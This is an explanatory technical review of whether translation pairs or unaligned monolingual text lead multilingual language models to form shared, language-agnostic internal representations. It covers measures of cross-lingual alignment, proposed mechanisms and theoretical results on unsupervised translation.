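# Parallel and Non-Parallel Training Data as a Source of Language-Agnostic Representations in Language Models

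## Translated text, unaligned text and what counts as a shared representation

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes and produces text in several languages. Nearly all of its training text is monolingual, such as English web pages, Finnish newspapers and Indonesian forum posts. A small share may be parallel data, which consists of passages in different languages that the corpus builders know to be translations of each other. The rest is called non-parallel or unaligned data.

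Researchers disagree about how translated text affects a model's internal representations. A model trained on millions of pairs like "The dog is asleep" and its Finnish translation has a direct cue that the two sentences are equivalent, and it may come to represent both by nearly the same internal state. The cue may also be superfluous, if unrelated text in the two languages is enough to produce the same result. An internal state that depends on what a text means and little on its language is a language-agnostic, or shared, representation. Such representations matter in practice for cross-lingual transfer, in which something learned in one language improves what the model does in another. Developers' practices also differ. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) point out in *Just Go Parallel* that some multilingual models are trained on translation pairs, while others are not, even though their corpora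 contain parallel collections.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026) built two corpora of 200 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of a word) for *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. The first has 160 billion English tokens and 40 billion Finnish tokens, with no translation pairs. The second has 155 billion English tokens, 35 billion Finnish tokens and 10 billion tokens of English sentences paired with their Finnish translations, which keeps the overall split at 80% English and 20% Finnish. One pair might be "Translate the English sentence 'The dog is asleep' into Finnish. Finnish: Koira nukkuu." The pairs use 60 such wordings to make the model less likely to depend on one format. If a model trained on the second corpus shares more between the languages than one trained on the first, the pairs are the likely cause. This comparison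 depends on how sharing is defined and on what counts as a corpus without translations.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Both corpora are used for the same training task. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. This procedure does not label translations, so when "Koira nukkuu" follows "The dog is asleep", the model is trained to predict it in the same way as any other text.

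A tokenizer splits text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which in these models has 50,280 entries for both languages together. Some entries, such as names, numbers and short word pieces, appear in both English and Finnish text. These anchor tokens could help a model connect the languages even where no translation exists. An experimenter can remove them by giving each language its own entries, so that the two languages have disjoint token spaces.

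The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 2,048 numbers in Leino and Tiedemann's models) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 24 of them here. At every position, each layer adds something to the vector, computed from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. In the notation of Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, slightly simplified, the step is

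h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + fⱼ(h(1, j − 1), …, h(i, j − 1)),

where h(i, j) is the vector at position i after layer j and fⱼ is the computation of that layer. This vector is the hidden state of the token at layer j. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers commonly average the hidden states of its tokens.

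### From translations to unrelated text

A prediction can draw only on earlier tokens in the same training sequence, which is 2,048 tokens long in Leino and Tiedemann's work. So it matters where a translation appears in the corpus as well as whether it appears. Several kinds of data fall between sentence pairs and wholly unrelated text.

| Kind of data | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Adjacent translations | "English: The dog is asleep. Finnish: Koira nukkuu." in one sequence |
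| Scattered translations | "The dog is asleep." in one sequence, "Koira nukkuu." in another, with nothing to connect them |
| Code-switched text | "The koira slept all day, ja sitten it ate my shoe." |
| Documents on the same topic | An English article and a Finnish article about how dogs sleep, by different writers |
| Unrelated text | An English bread recipe and a Finnish report on a boat race |
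| Incidental parallel data | A Helsinki hotel's web page that gives its breakfast hours in English and again in Finnish |

A corpus with adjacent translations and one with scattered translations can contain exactly the same sentences. Qorib and colleagues write an adjacent pair as plain text, with the name of the language before each sentence. For their scattered version, they shuffle the English halves so that a random English sentence follows each foreign one. The translations are still in the corpus, but the model can no longer use one sentence to predict the other. Even a corpus with no pairs can include text from translation collections. Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every corpus from these collections to keep the genres comparable, so their count of zero pairs apparently covers only translations that the model receives as pairs.

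In code-switched text, the writer alternates between languages without translating, for example by using the Finnish "ja sitten" ("and then") in an English sentence. Much of the code-switched text in experiments is synthetic, however. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert switches into existing text, at the level of words and of sentences. A program that swaps "dog" for "koira" needs a mapping between the two words, so its output contains implicit information about which words are translations of each other, which spontaneous language mixing lacks.

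Comparable corpora are monolingual collections of texts on similar topics in different languages. Church (2025) notes in *Comparable Corpora* that they are far easier to gather than parallel text, which exists for only a few genres, such as parliamentary debates and the Bible. *Meta-evaluation of comparability metrics using parallel corpora*, a 2014 paper, ranks linked Wikipedia articles and news stories about one event as strongly comparable, and British and German laws on immigration policy as weakly comparable. Church also recalls a lexicographer who rejected parallel corpora because she found translated language unnatural. In experiments, adding translations to a corpus may therefore change its style and genre as well as how closely meanings correspond across languages.

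Incidental parallel data are translations that occur in web text although nobody added them on purpose. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for them in 240 billion tokens of English, German, Spanish and French web text. They used a language detector to flag documents with a substantial mixture of languages, then had a large language model sort them. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual. Of that, 14% consisted of translations, such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionary sites and Airbnb listings. Another 72% was code-switched in a broad sense that includes foreign quotations and mixed-language forums, and the remaining 14% was accidental, such as a French notice about Flash Player at the end of an English text about forest fires. Translations therefore made up about 0.3%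 of the corpus, which is still a great deal of text at web scale. Unless someone has filtered a web corpus, a statement that it has no parallel data is best taken to mean that none were added deliberately.

### Three claims in one phrase

Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) note in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* that "alignment" has several meanings. It can refer to matching up words for machine translation or to making chatbots behave well. In the multilingual literature it usually means that a model represents similar meanings similarly across languages, but even this narrower sense covers different claims, and one can be true while another is false.

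The weakest claim about shared representations is that two languages are *alignable*, meaning that some simple map, such as a rotation, would bring their sets of representations together. A stronger claim is that they are *aligned*, so the two sets already coincide inside one model without a map. A different kind of claim is *transfer*, where the model can use in one language the knowledge or skill it learned in another.

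Ignoring rotation is reasonable when comparing vectors from different networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that gradient descent from the usual random starting weights has no preferred orientation, so two networks may well learn the same arrangement of points turned at different angles. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, make the more general point that which differences to ignore depends on the context. Within a single model, orientation does matter, as an example with four words in two dimensions shows. The Finnish vectors below are the English ones turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

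| English word | Vector | Finnish translation | Vector | Finnish word nearest to the English one by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | koira | (−1, 3) | vene (boat) |
| cat | (2, 2) | kissa | (−2, 2) | koira (dog) |
| bread | (−2, 1) | leipä | (−1, −2) | kissa (cat) |
| boat | (−3, −4) | vene | (4, −3) | leipä (bread) |

The two languages have identical geometry. The distance from "dog" to "cat" equals the distance from "koira" to "kissa", and so on for every pair, and rotating the Finnish words back by 90 degrees places them exactly on top of the English ones. Without that rotation, however, the languages are not aligned, because each English word is at a right angle to its translation and its nearest Finnish neighbour is always the wrong word. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that responds to a positive first number. In English the unit detects animals, since it responds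 to "dog" and "cat" but not to "bread" or "boat". In Finnish it responds only to "vene", the boat. The layers above apply the same weights to both languages, so they can't directly use a similarity that only an outside observer can recover by rotating the words.

Alignment also comes in degrees. If we undo the rotation and give every vector a third number that records its language, say 10 for English and −10 for Finnish, the Finnish word closest to "dog" is "koira", but "cat" is far closer to "dog" than "koira" is. Hämmerl and colleagues call alignment weak when a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. Strong alignment also requires the translation to be closer than any word with a different meaning in the original word's language. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) warns that weak alignment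 can look excellent even when the two languages lie far apart.

Transfer does not strictly need strong alignment. The unit that detects animals does not use the third number, so once the rotation is undone it works the same in Finnish as in English, even though the full vectors are still far apart. Hämmerl and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier that has learned a task from English representations should succeed in another language if it can find a projection in which the features relevant to the task outweigh the features of the language.

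Alignment does not guarantee transfer. A model might represent "koira" and "dog" similarly but answer a question about a particular dog only in Finnish, because it learned the link between the dog's name and the answer from Finnish tokens alone. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls this compartmentalization and distinguishes it from structural similarity between the languages. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) also distinguishes alignment from transfer. A study that finds "shared representations" may have established any one of the three claims, and which one usually depends on the measure it used.

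### What each measure can establish

Most of the geometric measures use translation pairs as test items. A researcher feeds the model, say, 2,000 English sentences and their Finnish translations, and compares the resulting vectors. Translations are therefore used even in studies of models that never trained on any, but only for measurement.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors directly, with no map in between:

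cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its average over translation pairs helps show whether states are aligned across languages within one model, but a high average can mislead when all of the model's vectors lie close together. Leino and Tiedemann therefore compare it with the average for randomly paired sentences.

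Precision at 1, or P@1, depends on rank rather than size. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines it for words as the percentage whose nearest word in the other language is the actual translation, and the same definition works for sentences. In the four-word example, P@1 is 0% and rises to 100% once the rotation is undone. P@1 measures weak alignment when computed on a model's raw states, and whether the languages are alignable when computed after a fitted map. The usual map is the rotation or reflection W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², where matching rows of X and Y hold the vectors of a sentence and its translation. Church describes the same procedure as standard practice for deriving bilingual dictionaries from word vectors. The test pairs should be new to the map, so *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026)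 fits it on 80% of its pairs and tests on the rest. The number of candidates also affects how impressive a score is, because a random guess is right one time in four among four words and one time in a thousand among a thousand sentences.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitted map at all. For each language one computes the similarity of every item to every other item, and then compares the two tables of similarities. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the tables, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the mean subtracted from each column of X and Y, the common linear version from Kornblith and colleagues is

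CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. A rotation leaves every similarity within a language unchanged, so the four English words and their turned copies score exactly 1. Pair each English word with the wrong Finnish word from the last column of the table instead, and the score drops to 0.27. Zhou and colleagues use a shuffled control of this kind to find out how much of a score comes from matching meanings. CKA speaks to the claim that languages are alignable. It does not supply the map, and a few directions with large variance can dominate it.

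Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, forgives more than a rotation. The procedure looks for a weighted sum of the English coordinates and a weighted sum of the Finnish coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentence pairs, then for the next such pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The score is the weighted average

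PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ,

in which ρᵢ is the i-th correlation and the weight αᵢ reflects how much of the first set of representations that direction accounts for. Stretching or shearing either language's space leaves the correlations as they were. Leino and Tiedemann choose PWCCA for this reason and call it invariant to linear transformations, but strictly only the correlations are. The weights depend on the coordinates of the first set, which is why Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as invariant neither to linear maps in general nor to rotations, and why swapping the two languages can change the score.

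Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot tell representations apart once they have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. A trustworthy comparison therefore needs many more sentences than dimensions, and Leino and Tiedemann use 20,000 pairs for 2,048 dimensions. Like a high CKA score, a high PWCCA score for two languages in one model is evidence that the languages can be aligned. It does not show that their states coincide, since the four-word example would also get a perfect score.

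To identify language-specific neurons, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, use a neuron's average activation on a sentence to predict the sentence's language, and score the prediction by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of English and Finnish sentences, a neuron whose activity is unrelated to language scores about 0.5, and a perfect detector of Finnish scores 1. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) instead records how often a neuron activates in each language and computes the entropy of those frequencies; low entropy indicates a language-specific neuron. Both methods require a cut-off. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the method of Kojima and colleagues because it leaves open how many neurons to select from the ranking, and Leino and Tiedemann report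 several thresholds side by side. Counts of language-specific neurons are indirect evidence of whether a model processes both languages with the same parts, since a neuron can respond similarly to both because it tracks meaning or because it tracks something trivial, such as punctuation.

All the measures so far are observational, whereas activation patching intervenes on the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copying a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied state carried the information that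 caused the change.

The multilingual version of patching uses prompts in two different languages. Suppose we patch a state from an English prompt about France into a Finnish prompt about Spain, and the model then names the French capital in Finnish. Its later layers must have been able to use an English state while processing Finnish, which is stronger evidence that the states are aligned than any similarity in the shape of the representations. Dumas and colleagues use patching to test whether a model represents the concept and the output language separately, so that either could change without the other. Zhou and colleagues patch between two separately trained models and rotate the state on the way. Success would show that the languages' states can be aligned in a way that matters for behaviour, but not whether they coincide without the rotation.

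Tests of transfer measure how well a model performs. One common test is to train a classifier on English examples, run it on other languages and report the drop in accuracy. The usual score for translation is BLEU, which measures the output's overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Raw accuracy is a flawed measure of transfer because a model that is simply better at Finnish will score higher in Finnish, even if nothing transferred from English.

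The cross-lingual equivalence score, CLeq, of Gaber and colleagues separates the two by controlling what the model has had the chance to learn. They insert 2,048 invented facts into the pretraining text, about made-up entities such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and vary how many times each fact appears in each language: 0, 20, 100 or 1,000. After training they test the model with multiple-choice questions and fit a straight line,

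acc_A(f) = α + β_A N_A(f) + β_B N_B(f) + ε,

where acc_A(f) is the accuracy in language A on fact f, N_A(f) and N_B(f) count the appearances of the fact in each language, and ε is the remaining error. The score is the ratio of the two slopes,

CLeq (from B to A) = 100 × β_B / β_A.

If a hundred appearances of a fact in Finnish raise accuracy on Finnish questions by four percentage points, and a hundred in English raise it by one, CLeq from English to Finnish is 25%. At 100%, an appearance in the other language raises accuracy as much as one in the language of the question, and at 0% it has no effect. Gaber and colleagues average the two directions to get a single figure per model. If a model learns all facts better, both gains grow in proportion and CLeq stays the same. The calculation fits a straight line to accuracy, which is an approximation, since accuracy rises quickly with the first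 appearances of a fact and then more slowly. Noise can push an estimate slightly below zero, which Gaber and colleagues take as a sign that little or nothing transfers.

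## Why translation pairs might create shared representations, and why unaligned text might do so too

Pretraining minimizes a loss that measures how badly the model predicts each next token, so representations that depend on meaning and little on language will arise only if they improve those predictions. Translation pairs could make such representations useful because the model can use a sentence in one language to predict its translation in the other. Unaligned text could also encourage them, because the model has to handle every language with a single set of parameters, and sharing representations may use fewer of them.

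### What a translation adds to a prediction

The loss on a token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. Suppose the text is "Koira nukkuu", Finnish for "The dog is asleep", and each word is one token. With no useful context, a model might give "Koira" a probability of 1/1,024 and then "nukkuu" 1/32, for a total loss of 15 bits. If the English sentence comes first, a model that can use it might give each Finnish word a probability of 1/2, which leaves room for other translations, and the total loss drops to 2 bits.

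Translations also make real sentences much easier to predict. In *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) trained translation systems between English and 20 other European languages on 190,733 sentences from the European Parliament, and measured the loss on test sentences with and without their source. The average loss on a Finnish sentence was 158.6 bits alone and 60.6 bits given the English. For an English sentence, it was 154.2 bits alone and 62.0 bits given the Finnish. The translation therefore removed about 60% of the loss in both directions. These models were small, and a large pretrained model would probably predict a sentence better without its translation, so the translation would remove fewer bits.

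To use the English tokens to lower its loss on the Finnish ones, the model has to move information from the first to the second. It does this through attention, which in each layer adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions to the state at the current position. After each batch of text, training computes the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. The Finnish prediction depends on the English hidden states, so its gradient passes back through them. The parameters that produced the state at "dog" change in a way that makes "koira" easier to predict from that state. The same state must also help to predict the English words that come after "dog". Training thus favors a state that later layers can use to predict both languages, and one compact way to achieve this is a state that holds the meaning and leaves the choice of language to the last layers.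 When a sequence contains only one language, no gradient from a Finnish prediction passes through an English state.

In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) made an early version of this argument about translation language modeling, in which the model fills in masked words in a sentence and its translation. The model can use context from either language to predict each word, which they expected to encourage it "to align the English and French representations".

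### How small the signal is

In the corpus of Leino and Tiedemann with the most translations, 5% of the tokens belong to translation pairs. Only the second half of a pair can use a preceding translation, so at most about 2.5% of all predictions benefit. Suppose an average token costs 3 bits and a translation removes 60% of that, leaving 1.2. The average loss over the corpus falls from 3 bits to

0.975 × 3 + 0.025 × 1.2 = 2.955 bits,

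a reduction of 1.5%. With 1% parallel tokens the reduction is 0.3%. Web text in which 0.3% of the tokens are incidental translations offers about 0.09%, and less if the two versions are too far apart to fit in one training sequence.

A small average effect can still matter, since most things a language model learns, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, lower the average loss by far less than 1.5%. At 1.8 bits for each of 5 billion predictions, Leino and Tiedemann's pairs could reduce the total loss by 9 billion bits, which is probably enough for the model to learn to translate. It is less clear that the model would do this by sharing internal states between languages, since several other solutions would reduce the loss equally.

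### Translating without sharing

A model could treat translation as a kind of copying. Language models contain induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Such a head can copy "Helsinki" or "1952" from an English sentence into its Finnish translation without representing their meaning.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified a second kind of head, the concept induction head, in four pretrained models. These heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and copy the word as a unit. To test both kinds, the researchers gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a parallel list, such as English translations, and disabled selected heads by replacing their output with its average on random text. Disabling the concept heads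 made the models worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms, but had little effect on tasks that depend only on a word's surface form. Disabling the ordinary induction heads made the models fail at copying nonsense tokens, although they could still translate (the results for one model, Pythia, were less clear).

These models therefore seem to translate words using representations of meaning, and Feucht and colleagues report that the concept heads output language-agnostic representations. This supports one step in the argument for parallel data. But the models also use these heads for English synonyms, so translation pairs may not have created them. A list of ten words is also much easier to translate than a paragraph.

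Even a circuit that works on meanings does not need aligned states, because an attention head multiplies whatever it copies by a learned matrix, which can perform a rotation. In the four-word example, a single head could rotate "dog" by 90 degrees as it copies it, giving exactly "koira". A model whose languages are alignable but not aligned could therefore get the full saving.

The mapping may also run in only one direction. Training on pairs that always put English first rewards English states from which later layers can predict Finnish. It gives no comparable reward for Finnish states that help predict English, because no English follows the Finnish within a pair. A model could therefore learn to look up Finnish words from English states while its Finnish states keep a separate format. In the European Parliament data, seeing the Finnish sentence reduces the bits needed to predict its English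 translation by 92.1, and seeing the English sentence reduces the bits needed for the Finnish by 98.0. A corpus with only one order offers only one of these reductions. Training on pairs in one order and testing translation in the other would help check whether the mapping is one-directional.

Finally, it's unclear how far the effect of pairs spreads to the other 95% of the corpus. A model that reads from left to right computes its state for "dog" before it sees any translation. If nothing before the sentence announces a translation, that state is the same as in an ordinary English document, so a change that makes the Finnish "koira" easier to predict from it affects all English text about dogs. An instruction such as "Translate the English sentence" before the sentence weakens this link, because the model can process announced translations separately. Translation pairs also don't train the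 model to answer a Finnish question with a fact from an English newspaper, so knowledge transfer is their least direct consequence.

### Why unaligned text might be enough

The case for unaligned text rests on limited capacity, common structure and anchor tokens.

A network with a limited number of parameters can lower its loss further if it computes something once for all its languages and uses the freed parameters for something else. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* after training eight-layer masked language models on English together with French, Russian or Chinese. They fine-tuned each model on English tasks, mainly natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), and tested it in the other language. When each language had its own copy of the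 bottom three layers, inference accuracy in the other language fell by 3.4 points on average. With the bottom six layers separate, it fell by 22.6 points. With separate token vectors as well, accuracy in Russian and Chinese dropped to about 35%, close to chance.

Shared layers clearly matter for transfer, but this doesn't establish the capacity hypothesis, because separating the layers removes the place where a common representation could form, whether or not parameters are scarce. Changing the size of the model is a better test, since smaller models should transfer better if scarcity drives sharing. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020), a study of a masked language model from Google, also attributes multilinguality to a limited number of parameters and raises the possibility that multilinguality conflicts with generalization. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual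 BERT* (2019) did not find that smaller models transfer better. Depth mattered more than the total number of parameters. A four-language model did about as well with 15% of its parameters as long as it was deep enough, and transfer got worse below some threshold. However, small models are worse at most things, so raw accuracy may hide an increase in sharing.

The second argument is that languages share structure because people use them to describe the same world, and the statistics of text reflect that world as well as grammar. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, note that GPT-3 gave a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". Finnish text presumably has a similar gap, and millions of such regularities would arrange Finnish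 words in roughly the same way as English ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends the idea from languages to all kinds of data, and Zhou and colleagues find that the geometry of representations can be aligned even between models that were each trained on a single language.

The argument depends on how much structure the languages share. In *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, reversing the word order of one of two otherwise identical languages destroyed multilinguality. Subject matter made less difference in experiments by Wu and colleagues. When they replaced the Wikipedia text in the other language with general web text, accuracy on natural language inference fell by 1.4 points and the named entity recognition score fell by 6.2. Shared structure also explains only why it should be possible to align the two languages' representations, and doesn't determine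 the angle between them.

Tokens that appear in two languages could align the languages' representations. A language model scores each candidate next token v by the product h·w_v, where h is the final hidden state and w_v is the token's vector. "Helsinki" has the same vector in English and Finnish. After "The capital of Finland is" and after "Suomen pääkaupunki on", the model lowers its loss by moving the state towards that vector, so two phrases with the same meaning end up with similar states although the corpus never pairs them. Related languages have many tokens in common. Lample and Conneau found that Nepali and Hindi have more than 80% of their tokens in common in a joint vocabulary.

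Wu and colleagues removed the anchors by putting a language label on every word in the vocabulary. Transfer on natural language inference fell by only about one point, so anchors were far from essential in their models. They also added anchors by swapping some words for dictionary translations, which helped most with Chinese. To help, an anchor presumably has to mean the same thing in both languages. The word "pain" means bread in French, so sharing it would pull the French representation of bread towards the English representation of suffering. When Gaber and colleagues wrote their Arabic training text in Latin letters, so that it shared many tokens but few meanings with English, CLeq was −0.3%.

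### The loss has no term that links matching words

Suppose English and Finnish have no tokens in common and no training sequence contains both. Write θ for the layers of the network, and E₁ and E₂ for the tables of token vectors in the two languages. The total loss is then a sum with one term per language,

L = L₁(θ, E₁) + L₂(θ, E₂).

The vector for "dog" appears only in L₁, and the vector for "koira" only in L₂. Finnish text therefore contributes nothing to the gradient on "dog", and no training step uses the words' shared meaning to move their vectors together. The languages affect each other only through the shared parameters θ.

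In most real models the separation is not quite this clean, because one output layer spreads probability over the tokens of both languages. At an English position with state h, training therefore also moves the output vector of "koira" slightly in the direction −p(koira)·h, away from the English state. This pushes the languages apart, but the effect fades once the model gives Finnish words almost no probability in English text. A shared output layer may still help overall. In Wu and colleagues' masked models, giving each language its own token vectors and output layer lowered inference accuracy by about three points more than removing the anchors did.

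The indirect pressure through θ could be strong. If "koira" has the same position among the Finnish vectors as "dog" has among the English ones, a single rule in θ, such as "after an animal, make verbs like sleep and eat more likely", improves prediction in both languages. But a large enough θ can hold two rules, one for each region of the vector space, and reach the same loss. Gaber and colleagues tested the extreme case of two copies of English with disjoint tokens. The model learned two similar sets of embeddings, but the embeddings of matching words did not correspond, and CLeq was −2.6%.

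A model may even have a reason to keep languages apart. Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, so the language of a sentence is a clue to its content. Suppose every birthplace is either Madrid or Bern, and Madrid accounts for 80% of birthplaces in one language and 20% in the other. If the two languages are equally common, then before learning any facts about individual people, a model that ignores the language can reach an average loss of 1 bit per birthplace, while a model that uses it can reach 0.72 bits. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model separates its languages early in training when language is both informative in this way and extractable, meaning easy to recognise from the tokens.

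Blum and colleagues tested this on models with about two million parameters, trained on invented sentences about when and where people were born and died. The two "languages" were sets of sentence templates with no words in common except names, cities and years. All the models learned the facts almost perfectly in the language of training, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. That accuracy rose when the researchers added new facts that evened out how often each city and year occurred in the two languages, even with no fact stated in both. It also rose when they replaced whole-word tokens with single characters, which make the language harder to recognise.

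On this account, translations help because they make the content of the two languages more similar. Each sentence in the experiment is a separate piece of training data, so a fact stated in both languages is more like a translation pair scattered through the data than one placed side by side. These tiny languages lack grammar and spell names identically, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in real pretraining.

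### When translation can be learned without pairs

Results in machine translation suggest that unaligned text often contains enough information to match two languages, though ordinary pretraining may not extract it. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) reached BLEU scores of 32.8 and 15.1 on two English–French test sets without training on any parallel sentences. Their system maps both languages into one space and learns to reconstruct sentences of either language from it. Ordinary pretraining does not explicitly require a shared space.

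Mariooryad, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the joint distribution of two sequences*, make the problem precise. Let x and y be sequences in two forms, such as text and speech, and let α, β and γ be the fractions of the data in which the learner sees only x, only y, or both. The loss, up to a constant, is

α KL(x) + β KL(y) + γ KL(x, y),

where each KL term measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. With no paired data, γ is 0 and only the separate terms remain. They call a model identifiable if getting x and y right separately forces it to get the pairing right as well.

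A cipher that consistently replaces each letter of an English text with another can be undone using only the frequencies of adjacent letter pairs, provided that the table of frequencies meets a mathematical condition that rules out certain symmetries. Mariooryad and colleagues broke such a cipher with about 140,000 characters and no paired text. The frequencies are not enough to fully undo the cipher if the language has two equally common, interchangeable symbols, because swapping them changes no frequency.

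Identifiability can also fail because the model is too powerful. If the part that produces y from x is flexible enough, it can ignore x and still fit y perfectly. Mariooryad and colleagues therefore restrict this part to a small window of x, so any long-range pattern in y has to come from x. A language model has no such restriction, so with enough parameters it can learn Finnish separately from English instead of treating Finnish text as translated English.

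Goldwasser and colleagues ask when a learner could translate without parallel data and without assuming that the two languages have similar grammar. In their example, the English corpus contains "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and a fourth sentence about what herring eat. The Welsh corpus contains "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" occurs in every sentence, so it should mean "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does, so it should mean "sharks", which would make "eog" mean "salmon" and "bennog" mean "herring".

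Their learner picks the translator whose outputs look most plausible as English. The theory requires that the true translator be one-to-one and belong to a known family of candidates, and that the learner's model of plausible English never give a correct translation a probability of zero. For languages whose sentences state relations between things, like the fish, they prove that with high probability the error is at most on the order of

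log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m),

where n is the number of things the English side can mention, r the number on the other side, d the average number of relations per thing, m the number of untranslated sentences, and α the degree to which the two sides agree about the world, from just above 0 to 1. More text shrinks only the second term. The first depends on common ground and complexity. Halving α quadruples it, and doubling d halves it, so richer languages are easier to match. The result concerns information only and leaves open how much computation the learner needs. It also assumes a learner that searches for a translator, which a language model does not do.

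These theories suggest a more modest role for parallel data, as a tie-breaker. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) study maps between two sets of unpaired data, such as images of handwritten digits and rotated copies of them. A map can reproduce the target distribution exactly and still turn every 4 into a 3. They prove that one correctly paired example removes this ambiguity if each input feature affects only a limited set of output features, in a pattern the theorem specifies, and the learner looks for the sparsest map that fits. In the four-word example, the single pair "dog" and "koira" also determines the rotation. Determining a rotation in 2,048 dimensions takes 2,047 independent pairs, which is still far fewer than the translations in Leino and Tiedemann's corpora. Pretraining does not search for the sparsest map,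 though, so the theorem does not show that a few pairs have this effect in a language model.

Matching whole distributions can also go wrong. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, consider a system that translates from two languages into a third through a common representation. They prove that its two error rates satisfy

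Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ d − ε,

where ε is the largest difference allowed between the distributions of the two languages' representations, and d is the difference between the distributions of the correct translations, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the Finnish texts are parliamentary speeches and the Swedish ones film subtitles, so that d is 0.9. Forcing the two sets of representations to within 0.1 of each other makes the error rates add up to at least 0.8, and one of them must be 40% or more.

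This counts against making two languages look alike in aggregate when their texts cover different subjects. It doesn't count against representations of meaning, because states that reflect meaning would keep speeches and subtitles apart, which makes ε large and the bound harmless. Zhao and colleagues also prove a positive result. If all languages express a common underlying content through encoders and decoders of a suitable form, it is enough to have translations for a number of language pairs proportional to the number of languages, so 20 languages would need on the order of 20 pairs instead of all 190.

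### What each account predicts

| Account | More translated text | Translations scattered, not adjacent | More tokens in common | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to a preceding translation | More sharing, in step with the predictions affected | Effect disappears | Unimportant | Unclear |
| Translations as tie-breakers | A jump at a tiny amount, then little change | Effect disappears | Can do the same job | Unclear |
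| Limited capacity | Little change | Little change | Helpful | Less sharing |
| Common structure | Little change | Little change | Unimportant | More similar geometry |
| Anchor tokens | Little change | Little change | More sharing | Unclear |
| Language as a clue to content | More sharing, as content evens out | Effect remains | More sharing | Unclear |

The clearest test of why translations help is to shuffle the corpus so that translations no longer sit next to each other. If they help because the model can attend to the preceding sentence, shuffling should remove the benefit. If they help by balancing the topics covered in the two languages, the shuffled corpus should do nearly as well.

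Changes in the amount of parallel data are harder to interpret. Leino and Tiedemann call it a common assumption that parallel data increases sharing, and they test it directly with corpora containing 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% parallel data. If sharing stayed the same across these corpora, the result would fit the capacity and structure arguments. It would also fit the tie-breaker account, because ordinary web text may already contain enough incidental translations to determine the orientation. Ruling out the tie-breaker account requires a corpus with no translations at all, which is easiest to guarantee with artificial languages.

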